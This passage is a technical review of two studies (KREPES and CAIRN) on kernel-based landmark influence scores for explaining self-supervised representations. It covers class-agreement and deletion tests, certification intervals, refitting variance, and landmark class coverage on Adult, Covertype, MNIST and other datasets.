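
A landmark ranks high if it is similar to the input and the objective changed its coefficients a lot. The vectors k(x_l, x)ΔA_l add up to the change in the representation of x, apart from a constant shift. Because the ranking uses only the lengths of these vectors, two landmarks whose contributions cancel can both rank near the top.

The sign of the score depends only on the kernel, since a length is never negative. Any objective fitted with the same kernel would therefore give the same sign, so negative scores can't establish that the objective pushes confusable images apart, for example an airplane away from a similar-looking bird, which is how Zarvandi and colleagues interpret them. With a radial basis kernel, no landmark could have a negative score.

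### Tests of the influence scores

Zarvandi and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked landmarks belong to the same class as the input. They compared this rate with the rate for the landmarks nearest to the input by cosine similarity in the network's latent space. Covertype is a dataset of forest plots labelled by vegetation type.

| Dataset | Top landmark, influence | Top landmark, nearest | Top 50, influence | Top 50, nearest |
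|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 76.2% |
| Covertype | 77.2% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 42.9% |

The influence scores did better in each case, by a wide margin on Covertype. But the two methods differ in both the kernel and the coefficient changes, so ranking by the tangent kernel alone would help show which difference matters. Like the identical class test that Hanawa and colleagues used, this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

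They also deleted the ten most influential landmarks and measured how much the confidence of a classifier based on 50 nearest neighbours fell. Across five datasets and three training objectives, it fell by 0.045 to 0.081, compared with at most 0.0012 for random deletions. If confidence is the share of neighbours in the winning class, the drop is two to four neighbours out of 50. Most random landmarks are far from any given input, so deleting them would have little effect on its neighbours. Deleting landmarks chosen only for their similarity to the input would be a harder comparison.

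The surrogate itself agreed well with the network. Zarvandi and colleagues trained a classifier on the representations from each, and the two classifiers' accuracies differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Kendall's τ between their class probabilities ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

Researchers can use the scores to look for bias. In the Adult data, the influential landmarks resembled the inputs more in gender and family relationship than in education or occupation. In FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the top landmark for Southeast Asian faces was East Asian in 33% of cases, and the top landmark for Indian faces was Indian in only 30%. These percentages also depend on the landmarks available. If few of them are Indian faces, faces from other groups will rank first more often, whatever the network learned.

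### Four approximations behind one ranking

The framework that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, CAIRN, starts from the same scores and asks whether the top K landmarks would stay the same without the approximations. For large networks, there are four of them:

- The tangent kernel covers all the network's outputs, but the computation uses only a few random combinations of them, called heads.
- A random sketch compresses the gradients, which have one entry per parameter.
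- The landmarks replace the full training set.
- The fit that produces the coefficients depends on its starting point and other choices.

KREPES uses a single head. For a small network with eight outputs and 1,864 parameters, Mukherjee and colleagues' formula implies that each kernel value has a standard deviation of about 50% of its size with one head, and about 13% with 16 heads. Such noise can easily reorder landmarks with similar scores.

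For one finished fit, their certificate puts an interval around each score. Write ω_l for ‖ΔA_l‖. The interval for landmark l extends by

ε_l = ω_l √(V_l/δ_l)

on each side, where V_l is an upper bound on the variance of the estimated kernel value, and the δ_l are shares of the total error probability δ that the user allows. The certificate applies if the lowest interval among the top K lies entirely above the highest interval among the others. The chance of certifying a wrong list is then at most δ.

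This guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so the test is very demanding. With 1,000 landmarks and δ = 5% split equally among them, each interval extends 141 standard deviations in both directions. If the two scores on either side of the cut are equally uncertain, they must differ by more than 283 standard deviations to pass. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the list is wrong.

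### The limit set by refitting

The certificate for one fit treats ω_l as fixed, but refitting changes it. Let κ be the exact kernel value, V the variance of its estimate, and ω̄ and τ² the mean and variance of ω_l over repeated fits. If the kernel estimate is independent of the fit, the variance of the score is

Vω̄² + κ²τ² + Vτ².

More heads and a wider sketch reduce V, which reduces the first and last terms. They don't change κ²τ², so a better kernel can't shrink the intervals below a certain limit.

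Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the limit with a synthetic network and 12 landmarks. The fifth and sixth scores differed by 0.000025, but certifying the top five would have required a gap of 0.0019, 76 times as large. Even with a perfect kernel, the required gap would have been 0.0007, 28 times the actual one.

A ratio of 28 is less serious than it sounds. If the example allowed a 5% error shared equally among the 12 landmarks, the required gap would be 31 standard deviations, so the standard deviation from refitting would be roughly the size of the actual gap. Fifth and sixth place could easily swap, but nothing suggests the whole list would change. Mukherjee and colleagues also caution that they estimated τ² from a finite number of fits, and that overlapping intervals don't prove a ranking is unstable.

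Both certificates assume the landmarks are fixed, so they don't cover the largest source of disagreement between two users, which is that they may have drawn different landmarks.

### Low error without class coverage

A set of landmarks can approximate K well and still leave out a whole class. Suppose a rare class contributes 0.5% of the trace of K and has no landmarks. If the landmarks reproduce every other class perfectly, the relative residual is still at most 0.5%.

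Mukherjee and colleagues measure coverage with a count from KREPES. They rank the landmarks by ω_l and count how many it takes to include every class. The best possible count is 2 for Adult and 10 for MNIST. Four selection methods had nearly the same residual on each dataset (0.51% to 0.65% on MNIST and 1.98% to 2.07% on Adult) but very different counts.

KREPES usually chooses landmarks with k-means++, which picks each new one at random, favouring samples far from those already chosen. Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with pivoted Cholesky, a greedy method that always adds the sample the current landmarks approximate worst. They ran pivoted Cholesky on both a simpler substitute kernel and the sketched tangent kernel.

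| Setting | k-means++ | Greedy, substitute kernel | Greedy, tangent kernel | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 17 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Adult, SimCLR | 15 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Adult, VICReg | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 67 | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 50 | 37 | 59 | 31 |
| MNIST, VICReg | 78 | 65 | 53 | 42 |

At worst, k-means++ needed 8.5 times as many landmarks as the best method in the same setting. The worst ratio for greedy selection was 1.55 with the substitute kernel, but 4 with the tangent kernel, which the explanation uses. Random selection had a worst ratio of 4.5, which was still better than that of k-means++.

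The ratio of 1.55 somewhat overstates how well the greedy method works, because it only compares methods with one another. On MNIST, even the best method needed 31 to 55 landmarks to cover ten classes. On Adult, the substitute kernel had a rank of only 96, so greedy selection chose 96 of the 1,000 landmarks and a separate rule chose the other 904. Greedy selection also ignores labels. In the four-sample example with the polynomial kernel, it does not favor C over B after choosing A, so it could still miss the negative class.

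Good coverage doesn't necessarily mean better representations. Zarvandi and colleagues compared five objectives on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy was higher with fewer landmarks, from 91.2% with 12 landmarks to 89.8% with 81. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran a reproduction on the Adult dataset, the number of landmarks ranged from 2 to 21, while accuracy stayed between 81.4% and 82.0%.

### Stable lists that fail the deletion test

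Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the single Gauss–Newton step with ordinary gradient-based training. In their comparison, this was 2.5 to 11.3 times faster than their reimplementation of KREPES, and its accuracy ranged from 0.31 points lower to 3.14 points higher. It also let them refit with different random seeds and compare the resulting lists.

The table shows how much the top ten landmarks by ω_l overlapped between seeds, where 1 means identical lists. It also shows the percentage of 30 random deletions that did less damage than deleting the top ten, which should be near 100 for a good ranking. KREPES gives the same list every time, so it has no overlap to measure.

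| Setting | Overlap between seeds, CAIRN | Deletion score, CAIRN | Deletion score, KREPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 7 | 23 |
| Adult, SimCLR | 1.00 | 97 | 70 |
| Adult, VICReg | 1.00 | 0 | 57 |
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 0.97 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, VICReg | 0.97 | 90 | 73 |

The lists hardly changed between seeds, so refitting was a much smaller problem here than the synthetic example might suggest. But a stable list can still be a poor explanation. On Adult with VICReg, the top ten were the same every time, yet every random deletion did at least as much damage as removing them.

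The ranking method also matters. When Mukherjee and colleagues ranked landmarks by the size of their contribution to the final representation, the score in that setting rose from 0 to 83. A landmark's contribution depends only on where the fit ended, unlike the change in its coefficients, which also depends on where the fit started. Studies disagree on which starting point is better. Zarvandi and colleagues got higher accuracy from the eigenvector start than from random coefficients in all nine of their comparisons, while Mukherjee and colleagues, who used a different training procedure, got lower accuracy from it in five of six.

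In a separate test by Mukherjee and colleagues, deleting the top ten had to do more damage than deleting any of 20 random sets. The ranking by ω_l passed in two of six settings. A random ranking would pass in two or more only 3% of the time, so the scores carry some information, but a user can't rely on them in any one case. One of the two passes was Adult with VICReg, which scores 0 in the table, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on details of the fit.
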